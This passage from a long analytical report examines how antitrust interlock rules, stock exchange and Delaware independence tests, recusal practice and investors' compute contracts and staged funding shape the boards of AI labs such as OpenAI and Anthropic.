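Section 8 may be more relevant today to Bret Taylor and Adam D'Angelo, who are OpenAI directors and the chief executives of Sierra and Quora, respectively. Chief executives are officers, so neither the observer question nor the agent theory arises. Whether the ban applies to Taylor depends mainly on whether OpenAI gets at least 2% of its revenue from its agent-building tools and any other products that compete with Sierra's. If it does, Taylor's promise to recuse himself would not be enough to comply with Section 8.

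Whether the ban applies to D'Angelo also depends on sales figures for Poe and ChatGPT. Poe's revenue might be too small for the ban to apply, or a court might treat Poe mainly as a customer that resells OpenAI's models. OpenAI has not published figures detailed enough for outsiders to settle either case.

### Musk's claim and the court's ruling

Musk first sued in federal court in August 2024. In November he added a claim that Hoffman and Templeton had created illegal interlocks between Microsoft and OpenAI. He then asked for an injunction to prohibit any new interlock and stop both companies from benefiting from confidential information they had exchanged through the old ones. Microsoft and OpenAI answered that there was nothing left to decide because neither Hoffman nor Templeton still attended OpenAI's board meetings.

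The U.S. Department of Justice and FTC filed their brief on 10 January 2025 and took no position on whether Microsoft or OpenAI had broken the law. They argued that a resignation is "not sufficient, on its own, to moot a claim", which would leave the court with nothing to decide. A company might create another interlock later, and the information its director learned might stay valuable for as long as it remained secret. In *TRW*, the appeals court let the case go ahead even though the director had resigned and promised to avoid such posts in future.

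Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers rejected Musk's interlock claim in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (4 March 2025). A plaintiff seeking an injunction must show a present or imminent injury when the claim begins. Templeton had left four months before Musk added the claim, and Hoffman had left well before that. Musk's lawyers cited interviews in which Hoffman sounded unhappy about leaving OpenAI's board, but the judge did not consider this evidence that he would return.

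The judge distinguished the case from *United States v. W.T. Grant* (1953), in which the shared director resigned only after the government had sued. The Supreme Court let that case continue because a defendant could otherwise stop the conduct until the case ended and then resume it. In Musk's case, the overlap had ended before he sued, so the judge wrote, "There was no claim to moot." She also declined to follow *TRW*, in which the FTC had filed its complaint after the resignation, because she thought later Supreme Court decisions prevented her from doing so.

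Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the interlock claim without deciding whether observers are directors, whether a charity's board counts or whether Microsoft and OpenAI compete. The 2026 trial did not address these questions. The jury found Musk had brought his remaining claims too late, and the judge accepted its verdict, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

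The order makes it harder for a private plaintiff to sue over an interlock that has already ended. It may restrict the agencies less, because *TRW* began as a proceeding inside the FTC, where the constitutional limits on who can sue in federal court do not apply.

### The agencies' position since 2025

The brief came ten days before Donald Trump returned to office, but the FTC's Republican commissioners supported most of it. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, joined by Melissa Holyoak, objected only to the argument that an interlock outside the wording of Section 8 could still be an unfair method of competition under the FTC Act. He agreed with filing the brief because of "the importance of the remaining issues", and did not object to the passages on observers, agents and resignation. Ferguson became the FTC's chairman that month, and if a court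 ruled that observers are not directors, his FTC might be reluctant to pursue them under the FTC Act.

The FTC has continued to act against ordinary interlocks. In September 2025 three directors resigned from the board of Sevita Health, which provides services to people with developmental or mental disabilities. Bloomberg Government's *Clayton Act Scrutiny's Rise Calls for Board Interlock Review* reports that they were also on the board of a similar company, Beacon Specialized Living Services. The FTC neither opened formal proceedings nor required a binding settlement, according to Paul, Weiss' *US Antitrust Agencies Continue to Focus on Interlocking Directorates*. A resignation can therefore still be enough to satisfy the agencies, whatever they argued in Musk's case.

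The Justice Department is now examining a firm's use of different people to sit on the boards of rival companies. *Andreessen Horowitz DOJ probe* (Stan, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report from August that the department was investigating the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Its co-founder Ben Horowitz is a director of Databricks, and its partner Martin Casado is a director of Fivetran. Both companies sell software for handling large amounts of data. The investigation had been running for almost a year and could still end without any action.

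A case against Andreessen Horowitz would let the courts rule on the agent theory, and a government win would strengthen the argument that Microsoft served on OpenAI's board through Templeton. The case would not settle whether an observer is a director. The 2025 brief remains the agencies' clearest public position on that question, and Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *All A-Board* (2026) still warned investors in January 2026 about readings of Section 8 that include observers.

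### How common shared directors are

Nili examined the boards of the S&P 1500, an index of American listed companies, from 2010 to 2016. He counted people who served on two or more boards in the same industry and called them *horizontal directors*. Their number and share rose over the period. The figures for 2016 depend heavily on how narrowly he defined an industry:

| Definition of an industry | Horizontal directors | Share of all directors with more than one board seat |
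|---|---|---|
| Broad industry group | 2,180 | 49% |
| Four-digit SIC code, an older official classification | 499 | 11.3% |
| NAICS code, the newer official classification | 369 | 8.4% |

By the broad definition, 81.1% of the companies had at least one horizontal director, compared with 26.8% by SIC code. A follow-up paper, *Horizontal Directors Revisited* (Nili, 2022), added six years of data and found that the practice was still about as common.

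These counts don't measure how many interlocks are illegal, because two companies with the same code may sell different products or serve different regions. Nili himself calls the codes a crude measure of competition. They could also miss rivals with different codes, such as a software company and a search engine company that both develop chatbots.

Miles and colleagues came closer to measuring actual competition. They used data from PitchBook, a company that tracks private investment and identifies direct competitors, and included private companies as well as listed ones. Among companies for which they had data on at least five board members, 8.1% shared a director with a direct competitor. At 9.9%, an investor had one employee on the company's board and a different employee on a rival's. Some companies had both kinds of overlap, and 13.4% had at least one, rising to 16.9% among IT and software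 companies. Some of these overlaps may be legal because the competing sales are small, but many companies do not seem to take the ban very seriously.

About 65% of the people who sat on two competitors' boards were leaders of investment funds with stakes in those companies. Such a fund can profit if its companies compete less, so its directors have a stronger motive to reduce competition than ordinary outside directors do. Because shared directors also bring expertise, Nili suggests limiting the ban to industries with few competitors and letting directors apply for a waiver before they join a second board. The ban would probably still cover the market for the most advanced AI models, because so few companies can build them.

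### Ties and influence outside the ban

Section 8 stops applying to executives the day they leave a company, so it did not cover Greene or Jeff Weiner. If Kevin Scott had acted on his half-joking offer to resign from Microsoft and join OpenAI's board, the wording of the ban would not have covered him, even if everyone expected him to return to Microsoft. The agencies could have argued that he was still Microsoft's agent, but they would have had to prove it.

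Personal relationships, such as Shivon Zilis's with Musk, are also outside the ban unless the person is acting as a rival's agent.

A shareholder with no one on the board does not create an interlock, however large its stake, so the ban does not affect Amazon's and Google's holdings in Anthropic. Owning shares in two rivals is not illegal in itself, so Section 8 does not stop Microsoft from investing in both OpenAI and Anthropic. Other laws, including the UK's merger rules on influence over a company's policy, can apply to large shareholdings.

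Shareholders may still affect who joins a board. In *Common Ownership Directors*, Eldar, Nili and Pinnington studied American listed companies from 2000 to 2019 and found that companies in the same industry were more likely to share a director if they also shared institutional shareholders. The link was strongest for long-term investors and weak for the three largest fund managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street. Long-term investors may recommend directors they already know, but they may also choose companies with similar directors, so the correlation does not prove that the shareholders arranged the appointments.

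Section 8 also does not restrict who may object to a candidate. If Altman had proposed a current Google executive in 2023, Nadella could have cited the ban as a reason to refuse. He could not cite it against Greene or Gordon, but Section 8 did not prevent him from opposing them or OpenAI from deferring to him. An investor can give up its own seat to comply with the ban and still use its money and computing power to influence who gets the other seats.

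## Independence rules and how boards handle a conflicted director

Section 8 forces few people off boards. For most other competitor ties, the other board members decide whether a director is independent enough to take part in a decision. An *independent director* has none of the ties that a given rule treats as compromising, but stock exchanges, courts and charity regulators look for different ties.

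OpenAI used the word "independent" loosely. In 2023, on the web page about its structure, it described the nonprofit's board as majority independent and said that independent directors held no equity in OpenAI. By that autumn three of the six directors were OpenAI executives, so the description was true only if at least one of them counted as independent. That was most likely Altman, who held no equity directly. D'Angelo presumably counted too, although he ran Poe.

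### The stock exchanges' tests

Most large American companies list their shares on Nasdaq or the New York Stock Exchange. Both exchanges generally require a majority of a company's directors to be independent, which they define through fixed limits and a judgment by the board. The board cannot classify a director who exceeds a limit as independent. Before it classifies any other director as independent, it must find that no other relationship compromises that director's independence. NYSE (2026) sets out its version of these rules in its listing manual.

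| | Nasdaq | New York Stock Exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Job at the listed company | None in the past three years | None in the past three years |
| Pay from the listed company, apart from directors' fees | At most $120,000 in any 12 months of the past three years | At most $120,000 in any 12 months of the past three years |
| Posts at a trading partner that count | Executive officer, partner or controlling shareholder | Any current employee |
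| Limit on payments to or from the trading partner | $200,000 or 5% of the recipient's revenue, whichever is more | $1 million or 2% of the trading partner's revenue, whichever is more |
| Financial years checked for those payments | The current year and the past three | The past three |

Both exchanges also count certain ties of close relatives, and both exclude people with recent links to the company's auditor.

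The payment limits rise with revenue, so they are high for executives of very large companies. Amazon's revenue in 2025 was more than $700 billion. If one of its executive officers joined Anthropic's board, Anthropic could pay Amazon about $35 billion a year for cloud computing and chips before the executive failed Nasdaq's payment test. The New York Stock Exchange's limit would be about $14 billion. Nasdaq also excludes payments that arise solely from investments in the listed company's shares, so Amazon's purchases of Anthropic stock would not count.

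Nasdaq's limit for payments to Anthropic depends on Anthropic's revenue, which Mowshowitz puts at $16.8 billion for the third quarter of 2026. Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, sits on Anthropic's board. If Anthropic's revenue continued at that pace, Novartis would have to spend about $3.4 billion a year on Claude before he failed Nasdaq's independence test.

Neither exchange sets a limit on ties to a competitor. A director with $20 million of a rival lab's shares would pass every fixed test, and so might the rival's chief executive if the two labs did not do business with each other. The exchanges adopted these rules in 2003, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, when the main worry was that directors were too close to the executives they supervised. NYSE still describes its concern as "independence from management", so it does not treat even a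 large holding of the listed company's stock as disqualifying.

A board might decide that a director's tie to a competitor means the director is not independent, and Nasdaq's rules make that finding easier than the New York Stock Exchange's (NYSE) do. Nasdaq's general test covers any relationship that the board believes would interfere with a director's independent judgment. The NYSE test covers a "material relationship with the listed company", and owning a rival's shares is not obviously one. On either exchange, the directors who decide will have to work with the person they are judging.

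Anthropic does not have to meet all Nasdaq's requirements. A listed company is a *controlled company* if one person, group or company holds more than half of the votes for its directors. A controlled company does not need a majority of independent directors or a fully independent nominating committee, but its audit committee must still be independent. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the Long-Term Benefit Trust's power over the board gives Anthropic this status, and that the company is using the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the nominating and governance committee. OpenAI could probably claim the same exemption if it listed, because the Foundation appoints all its directors.

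Under the New York rules, a company that has contractually promised an outside party, such as an investor, the right to nominate directors need not put those nominees through its independent nominating committee's process.

### Delaware's test and the 2025 amendments

Delaware judges traditionally assess each director's independence separately for each decision, without a fixed list of criteria. They consider whether something other than the company's interest would be likely to sway the director's vote. The same person may be independent for a vote on executive pay but not for a vote on a merger.

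In *Beam v. Stewart* (2004), the Delaware Supreme Court held that moving in the same social circles as Martha Stewart did not compromise the independence of her company's directors. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the court doubted the independence of a retired executive of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker, because he owed his career to the family that ran the company and the family had led a campaign that put his name on a college building.

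Exchange rules have long played some part in these cases. *Sandys v. Pincus* (2016) concerned the games company Zynga. Two of its directors, John Doerr and Bing Gordon (whom Nadella later opposed at OpenAI), were partners at Kleiner Perkins. The firm owned 9.2% of Zynga and had also backed a company co-founded by the wife of Zynga's controlling shareholder. Zynga's board had not classed the two as independent under Nasdaq's rules, and the court was reluctant to be more lenient than the board. Failing the exchange's test was therefore strong evidence that a director was not independent, though passing it was only weak evidence of independence.

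In March 2025 Delaware's legislature gave much more weight to a board's finding that a director meets the stock exchange's independence test. Under amendments known as SB 21, if a listed company's board makes this finding, courts must presume that the director is disinterested in any transaction to which the director is not a party. Shareholders can rebut this presumption only with "substantial and particularized facts" showing that the director has a material interest in the deal, or a material relationship with someone who does. A nomination by an investor with an interest in the deal is not, by itself, evidence against the presumption.

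Shareholders argued that the amendments unconstitutionally limited the powers of Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears most of the state's corporate disputes. They also objected to applying the new rules to some past transactions. The Delaware Supreme Court rejected both arguments in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy* in February 2026, so the presumption remains in force.

Suppose a director of a listed lab votes to license technology to a rival in which the director owns $20 million of shares. The exchange's independence test does not cover this holding, yet a director who passes the test is presumed disinterested. A shareholder who knew about the holding could probably rebut the presumption, particularly if the shares were a large part of the director's wealth, but directors do not usually have to publish their holdings in other companies. The amendments let shareholders with a proper purpose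 inspect the independence questionnaires that directors fill in, but these help only if the company's questions cover competitors.

The presumption has applied to Anthropic since its shares began trading. It would apply to OpenAI's business only after a listing.

### Charities

Independence rules for charities focus on people who receive money from the organisation. In California, no more than 49% of a charity's directors may be people it has paid for services in the past 12 months, or their close relatives. Reasonable pay for serving as a director does not count. The limit applies only to charities incorporated in California, so it does not bind the OpenAI Foundation, a Delaware corporation, though California's attorney general also supervises the foundation's charitable assets.

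OpenAI set a different rule when it created its for-profit business in 2019. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold financial stakes in the business at one time, and only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. This addressed the danger that directors would put profit ahead of the charity's purpose, but a director who had invested only in a rival lab could still vote on everything.

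The tests would treat the same two people quite differently:

| Test | Left a paid job at the organisation two years ago | Owns $20 million of a rival's shares |
|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq | Not independent | Independent, unless the board finds otherwise |
| New York Stock Exchange | Not independent | Probably independent |
| Delaware's case-by-case test | Depends on the decision | Depends on the decision |
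| California's charity limit | Does not count towards the 49% | Does not count towards the 49% |

### From disclosure to resignation

Suppose a lab is choosing between Amazon and Microsoft for a $10 billion computing contract, and one of its directors owns a large block of Amazon shares.

Directors usually disclose their outside posts and investments in an annual questionnaire and report changes during the year. The company's lawyers then compare the answers with the agenda before they send out the board papers. Delaware's protection for transactions in which a director has an interest requires the board or a committee to know the material facts about both the interest and the contract. For example, a director who owns Amazon shares would need to tell the other directors that the shares are in Amazon and roughly what they are worth, not just mention "some technology investments".

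The other directors then decide whether the interest is serious enough for recusal. If it is, the director should leave before the discussion starts, not just before the vote, and the minutes should record when they left and returned. The director should not lobby colleagues or staff about the contract beforehand. Delaware law counts a conflicted director toward the quorum, the minimum attendance for a valid meeting, so one recusal need not stop the board from acting. A majority of the disinterested directors can approve the contract, provided they act in good faith and without gross negligence.

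If most of the board has a conflict, Delaware's protection requires a committee of at least two directors whom the board has found to be disinterested. A good committee hires its own lawyers and bankers and has the power to reject the deal, because otherwise it could only bargain over terms the conflicted directors had already chosen. Alternatively, disinterested shareholders can approve the deal in an informed vote, or the company can prove in court that it was fair.

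The board may also withhold papers, such as those containing Microsoft's confidential price. But Delaware directors ordinarily have a right to all information reasonably related to their position, and the majority cannot deny a director information simply because of a disagreement. It is safer for the director to agree in advance not to receive papers on certain subjects.

When these measures would apply too often, the director should resign. A Delaware board can ask for a resignation but generally cannot remove a fellow director, because that power belongs to the shareholders. At Anthropic, the Trust could remove any of the four directors it elects. The OpenAI Foundation could remove any director of the business. The Foundation's own directors can remove one another, and the board removed Altman this way in 2023.

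### Passing board information to an investor

Directors nominated by investors often work for them, and the investors usually want to know what happens at board meetings. In *Kalisman v. Friedman* (2013), the Delaware Court of Chancery considered how much information a board could withhold from such a director. Jason Kalisman was a director of Morgans Hotel Group and a founder of its largest shareholder, OTK Associates. The other directors had planned a major refinancing without him and kept their lawyers' advice from him.

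The court ordered the company to give Kalisman information from the period before he and the board had openly become adversaries. It named three ways for a board to keep legal advice from a director:

- The director can agree to the restriction beforehand.
- The board can openly appoint a special committee with its own lawyers.
- The board can withhold advice once the director's opposition is so plain that they can no longer expect the company's lawyers to be acting for them too.

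The court also wrote that when a director is understood to represent an investor, the investor is generally entitled to the same information as the director. *Icahn Partners v. deSouza* (2024) limited this rule. An employee of the investor Carl Icahn had won a seat on the board of Illumina, a gene-sequencing company, and had passed privileged documents to Icahn. Icahn owned only about 1.4% of Illumina and had no contractual right to a board seat, and the employee did not run Icahn's funds. The court held that the employee could not share the documents.

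A platform investor with a contractual right to appoint a director would be in a stronger position than Icahn. If Microsoft had such a right at OpenAI, its nominee could probably share board information with Microsoft unless the two companies had agreed otherwise. The nominee's duty of loyalty would still forbid sharing OpenAI's product plans to help Microsoft compete. But an executive who had read the plans would have trouble ignoring them, so OpenAI would need to limit access to such information in the agreement that created the seat.

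This default is less dangerous with a purely financial investor. Before the IPO, according to loops, holders of Anthropic's voting preferred stock elected one director, Yasmin Razavi. She is a partner at Spark Capital, a venture firm with no AI models of its own. A venture firm might still pass a lab's plans to another company it has backed.

Board observers have no statutory right to information and normally owe the company no fiduciary duty, so their contract determines what they see and what they may do with it.

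### Waiving opportunities and restricting competitors

Loft's president lost his Pepsi shares under the *corporate opportunity doctrine*. Broadly, directors may not take a business opportunity for themselves if the company could afford it, it fits the company's line of business, and taking it would conflict with their duty to the company. This caused difficulty for venture capitalists, because someone on the boards of several software companies may hear of one opportunity that would suit them all.

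In 2000 Delaware added section 122(17) to its corporate law. It lets a company use its charter or a board decision to give up, in advance, its claim to specified business opportunities or classes of opportunity. Hundreds of American public companies had adopted such waivers by 2017, when the legal scholars Gabriel Rauterberg and Eric Talley published the first large study of them.

The model charter of the National Venture Capital Association, a trade group whose documents many start-ups use, contains a typical waiver. It lets investors and directors who are not employees keep an opportunity unless someone offered it to them expressly and solely because they were directors of the company. For example, a director of an AI lab who heard at a conference that an AI start-up was for sale could buy it. If the start-up's founder had approached the director only to reach the lab's board, the lab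 would keep its claim to the opportunity.

Such a waiver does not permit a director to use the company's secrets, but it can make misuse harder to prove. Alarm.com, a home-security company, sued its investor ABS Capital after ABS bought a stake in a competitor. ABS had held seats on Alarm.com's board, and Alarm.com's charter had allowed ABS to invest in competitors. Delaware's Court of Chancery dismissed the suit in 2018. The court would not infer that ABS had misused trade secrets merely because ABS had known them and then invested in a rival, which the parties had expected might happen.

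A start-up that grants this freedom therefore has good reason to restrict information. The association's model investors' rights agreement gives large shareholders regular financial reports and the right to inspect the company's records, but lets the company deny both to competitors. The company can also exclude an investor's board observer from part of a meeting to protect a trade secret, to avoid a conflict of interest, or because the investor is a competitor.

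The model defines a competitor as anyone engaged, directly or indirectly, in the company's business, but exempts a financial firm that owns less than 20% of a rival and has no right to a seat on its board. The parties can change that percentage. A venture fund with 5% of OpenAI could therefore receive Anthropic's reports, but Google, which makes Gemini, could not. A lab that copied this wording unchanged might find it unworkable with a platform investor, because Google, for example, can't build data centres for Anthropic without knowing how much computing Anthropic expects to need. The practical solution is to give Google's supply team the forecasts and forbid it to share them with the people who develop Gemini. This *information barrier* depends on controls inside Google that Anthropic cannot easily inspect.

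### Where recusal fails

Recusal works best on isolated decisions. Eric Schmidt was chief executive of Google when he joined Apple's board in 2006, a year before Apple released the iPhone. Google then developed Android, a rival phone system, and announced an operating system for computers. Schmidt began leaving Apple's meetings when the iPhone came up. He resigned in August 2009, and Steve Jobs, Apple's chief executive, said that Schmidt would otherwise have had to sit out more and more of the meetings.

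By then Schmidt had been a director for three years. Recusal could not undo what he had learned before the companies became rivals, and it also deprived Apple of much of the advice it had invited him to give. AI labs could lose much of a conflicted director's advice sooner, because a new model affects their products, hiring, budget and computing contracts all at once.

Recusal can change who controls a vote. The Trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, so if one of those four sits out, the remaining six are split evenly between the Trust's choices and everyone else's. In early October 2026 one of the Trust's four seats was vacant, according to loops, so the recusal of one more Trust-elected director would have left the other two outnumbered three to two. The charter then in force also let the chief executive break ties. Directors owe their duty to the whole company and do not have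 to vote in blocs, but the Trust's majority matters most when they disagree. The Trust therefore has a stronger reason than an ordinary shareholder to avoid candidates who would often have to recuse themselves.

### What OpenAI adopted

The law firm WilmerHale's inquiry into Altman's dismissal found that a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety, led to the firing, as Stokel-Walker notes. When OpenAI announced the outcome in March 2024, it also said it was adopting new governance guidelines, strengthening its conflict-of-interest policy, setting up a whistleblower hotline and creating more board committees.

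OpenAI did not explain in the announcement how its conflict policy had changed. Two months earlier, *Wired* had reported that the company would no longer give the public the policy and other governing documents, although it had promised for years in its tax filings to provide them on request. Outsiders therefore could not tell from the announcement whether the stronger policy covered shares in competitors, or who decided when a director had to leave the room.

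The conditions that the attorneys general of California and Delaware set for OpenAI in October 2025 are much more specific. The Safety and Security Committee must remain a committee of the charity, the OpenAI Foundation. It can require changes to safety measures and halt the release of a model, even one that meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Its chair must be a Foundation director and may not sit on the board of the business, but can attend that board's meetings. The chair also receives the information regularly given to the business's directors, and anything else they are given on safety and security.

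This arrangement separates the power to stop a release from any duty to the business's shareholders. As chair, Zico Kolter can read the revenue forecast but owes investors no duty to meet it. His observer seat gives the charity access to the company, unlike Microsoft's, which gave an investor access to the charity.

Delaware also gave the Foundation a year from the restructuring to have at least two directors, including the committee's chair, who did not sit on the business's board. Paul Christiano's appointment in September 2026 brought the number to two, about a month before the deadline. Delaware's protection for conflicted transactions also requires a committee to have at least two directors. If the Foundation had to negotiate with the business over money or access to its models, every other Foundation director would be a director of both parties. Kolter and Christiano could in principle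 negotiate for the charity alone, although two people are a small group to negotiate with a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

The published conditions address the conflict between profit and mission but contain little about competitors. A safety chair with a large stake in a rival lab would satisfy the rule about sitting on only one board, but could gain by delaying an OpenAI release. OpenAI would have to rely on its conflict policy to prevent that.

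### What Anthropic adopted

Anthropic's main safeguard applies to the trustees who choose its directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* calls them "financially disinterested", meaning they do not lose money if a director they appoint votes to delay a profitable model.

The description refers specifically to a financial stake in Anthropic. Someone with a large holding in OpenAI could be disinterested in that sense and still prefer weak directors at Anthropic. Someone with shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, would have a more complicated interest, because Alphabet competes with Anthropic and owns 13.4% of it.

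A trustee could also have an interest in donations from Anthropic or its co-founders. Lichtenberg reports that the company has put 846.8 million of its shares, about 5% of the total, into a Public Benefit Fund, and that each co-founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. The Trust's chair, Neil Shah, runs a large health charity of the kind that might hope for grants from such donors. This is at most a potential conflict. The exchanges' tests cover directors, not trustees, and the two exchanges treat such gifts differently. On Nasdaq, an executive officer of a charity could not count as an independent director if the company gave the charity more than $200,000 or 5% of the charity's revenue in a year, whichever is more. Under the New York Stock Exchange rules, gifts to a director's charity do not count towards the payment limit, but the company must disclose them if they exceed $1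 million or 2% of the charity's revenue in a year, whichever is more.

Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Anthropic employees lose their Class E voting stock if they go to work for a competitor. If Mowshowitz is right that the founders and employees can together overrule the Trust, this rule keeps people who work for a rival from helping them do so.

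The stock has no economic rights, so losing it costs a departing employee nothing financially. The loss should therefore do little to discourage anyone from leaving, unlike the noncompete agreements that California refuses to enforce. The rule is also narrow, since it covers a new job and only this class of stock. A former employee now at Google can still buy Class A shares on Nasdaq and vote them in the election of the three directors the Trust does not choose, though the founders' 50.1% would normally decide the result.

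## How investors gain influence without a board seat

The rules on interlocks, independence and recusal concern people in the boardroom, so they barely apply to an investor with nobody there. Such an investor can still influence a lab through its contracts with the lab. If a lab has agreed to buy an investor's computing power for the next ten years, even independent directors have to plan around that purchase.

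### The Federal Trade Commission's study

Much of what outsiders know about the early contracts comes from *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a report by the FTC's technology staff. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the agency order a company to answer written questions about its business, management and relations with other companies, even when the agency is not building a case. In January 2024 the FTC sent such orders to Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent company Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic.

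The orders covered Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's separate partnerships with Anthropic. By the time of the report, Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion, Amazon $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion. The agency demanded the agreements and senior managers' analyses of them. It also asked how far each investor could influence its partner's product launches, prices and hiring, and whether the investor had board seats or other oversight rights.

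The staff had to protect the companies' trade secrets, so they blacked out many passages and often wrote only that "at least one" partnership had a certain term. As a result, readers usually cannot tell whether Microsoft, Amazon or Google held a given right. The companies' documents ran only to September 2024, and the staff did not collect evidence from other cloud providers or AI labs. They did not assess whether anyone had broken the law or try to measure the effect on competition.

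Two Republican commissioners voted to publish the report but dissented from its last main chapter. In that chapter, the staff listed "areas to watch": other labs' access to computing power and talent, the cost to a lab of changing its cloud provider, and investors' access to sensitive information. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, called this speculation. The study had taken less than a year and covered only three partnerships, so he thought it could not support broad conclusions about the industry, or even about those partnerships. He advised readers to skip the chapter or read it with "tremendous skepticism". Holyoak (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, shared these concerns. She also suggested that future work could examine whether contracts between such companies restrict free speech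 in consumer products.

The objection is a fair criticism of the staff's predictions about competition, which would need evidence from many more companies. It matters less for the staff's description of the contracts, which both commissioners thought worth publishing. Ferguson also wrote that the agency must stop big technology companies from using control of AI developers to "blunt any potential competitive threats".

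### Consultation, notice and release terms

FTC staff found that at least one partnership let the investor's executives advise the lab, and at least one gave the investor advance notice of important decisions. Notice gives an investor time to object or to offer the lab something better, though neither right lets it decide anything. In November 2023 Microsoft learned of Altman's dismissal only 10 to 15 minutes before he did. With a week's notice, Nadella could have offered to hire OpenAI's staff before the directors voted, and they might have voted differently.

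The staff noted that investors had used these rights to varying degrees. The published text gives no example of a consultation that changed a lab's decision, so the rights are better evidence that investors could influence labs than that they did.

Terms on exclusivity and equal treatment affect more specific decisions, such as when a lab releases a model. In at least one partnership, the lab could not release a new model through its own developer service until the investor's cloud also had it, or keep a substantially better version for its direct customers. One investor described simultaneous release as its "core ask" and also sought equal treatment on features, prices and marketing.

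Such a term may force a lab to delay a model's release until the investor's engineers are ready. It could also hinder a cautious release in which the lab tries the model on its own customers first, unless the contract makes an exception for testing.

### Commitments to buy computing power

In the early deals, investors got much of their money back as cloud spending. According to press reports cited by FTC staff, Anthropic agreed in September 2023 to spend $4 billion on Amazon's cloud over five years, as much as Amazon's first investment. Anthropic also committed at least $3 billion to Google, more than Google had invested. The staff found documents suggesting that several of the companies saw the investments and the cloud spending as linked, although one cloud company had said publicly that separate teams negotiated them. One investor wrote internally that it risked little by building data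 centres for its partner, because it could use them itself or rent them to others if the lab ran out of money.

By 2026 Anthropic's commitments had grown far larger than the investments. The minimum commitments in the table come from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026), which took them from the amended prospectus. The figures on investment and contract length come from *Amazon and Google will own 28% of Anthropic after its IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) and *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026).

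| Supplier | Money it has invested in Anthropic | Least that Anthropic must spend | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | About $33 billion | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 |
| Amazon | About $18 billion | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 |
| Microsoft | Up to $5 billion agreed in 2025, plus shares bought at the listing | $44.9 billion | Until 2033 |

Anthropic owes these minimums whether or not it uses the computing power, though it pays only as the suppliers deliver. It can end any of the three contracts if the supplier seriously breaches it and does not fix the breach, according to AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026). It can also end the Microsoft contract for certain blocks of capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver.

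Anthropic's commitments to buy computing from Google and Amazon make it more expensive for its board to slow down. Spread evenly over the contracts, the minimum payments come to between $27 billion and $28 billion a year, about two-fifths of Anthropic's annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026. If the directors held back a new model for safety reasons, Anthropic would give up that model's revenue and still owe these payments. It could recover some of their value by using the idle machines for research or to serve existing models.

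Revenue growth has so far made Anthropic's computing commitments easier to meet. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company spent about twice its revenue on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2025, and 55% of its revenue a year later. The ratio would worsen again if sales stalled, because the minimum payments would still apply.

A guaranteed minimum also gives the investor less reason to interfere when the lab looks for another supplier. Amazon will receive its $110 billion even if Anthropic signs its next large contract with someone else. Amazon risks only the business it hopes to win above that amount, so it would lose less supply profit than the size of the contract suggests.

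Technical ties can keep a lab with a supplier after the contract ends. Amazon and Google each design AI chips that customers can use only through their clouds, and a lab has to rewrite some software to switch chips. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move to Microsoft's Azure, but changes to its public code suggest it was still moving in December 2020. Anthropic limits this dependence by running its models on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. It has also contracted for up to $120.5 billion of capacity from SpaceXAI, one of Musk's companies, so it can add computing power without going to its three cloud investors.

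### Money released in stages

An investor can promise money but pay it only when the lab meets certain conditions. Rijo found in the contracts filed with Anthropic's prospectus that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, while Amazon's conditional funding depends on computing capacity. Anthropic blacked out both sets of targets.

A revenue target could influence what Anthropic charges and when it releases a model. If further safety tests would push a profitable release past the deadline, Anthropic could miss out on Google's money as well as the sales. But its revenue has grown so quickly that it may often have been certain to meet its target, in which case the target would have no such effect. A capacity condition gives Anthropic a reason to use more of the investor's equipment.

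Broadcom's financing has the narrowest conditions. The chip company has agreed to accept up to $42 billion in loan notes from Anthropic instead of rent on equipment it leases to Anthropic. Anthropic receives no cash and cannot spend the credit on chips from Broadcom's competitors. The notes carry 9% annual interest, or 13% if issued during a "breach period" under the contract.

Anthropic became less dependent on conditional funding when it listed its shares. It announced that it had sold 313,253,007 non-voting shares in a $26 billion private sale, at the public offering price of $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). Most of the buyers already supplied Anthropic with chips or computing power, directly or through other companies.

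Google bought about $10 billion of the shares, and Zinner reports that this halved the $20 billion of conditional funding Anthropic could still request from Google. AMD paid $2.5 billion, which counts towards its earlier promise to invest up to $5 billion as Anthropic received and installed AMD's chips. The two companies had therefore already promised nearly half of the money in the private sale, but Anthropic benefited by receiving it before meeting the remaining conditions.

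The public offering brought Anthropic a further $91.6 billion before fees. It expects to keep about $117 billion from the two sales after expenses, compared with $70.7 billion of contractual commitments due in the year after September 2026. Anthropic could therefore probably do without any one supplier's conditional money for now. It may need more outside funding in the longer term, because its commitments total roughly $900 billion.

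### Sales through the investors' clouds

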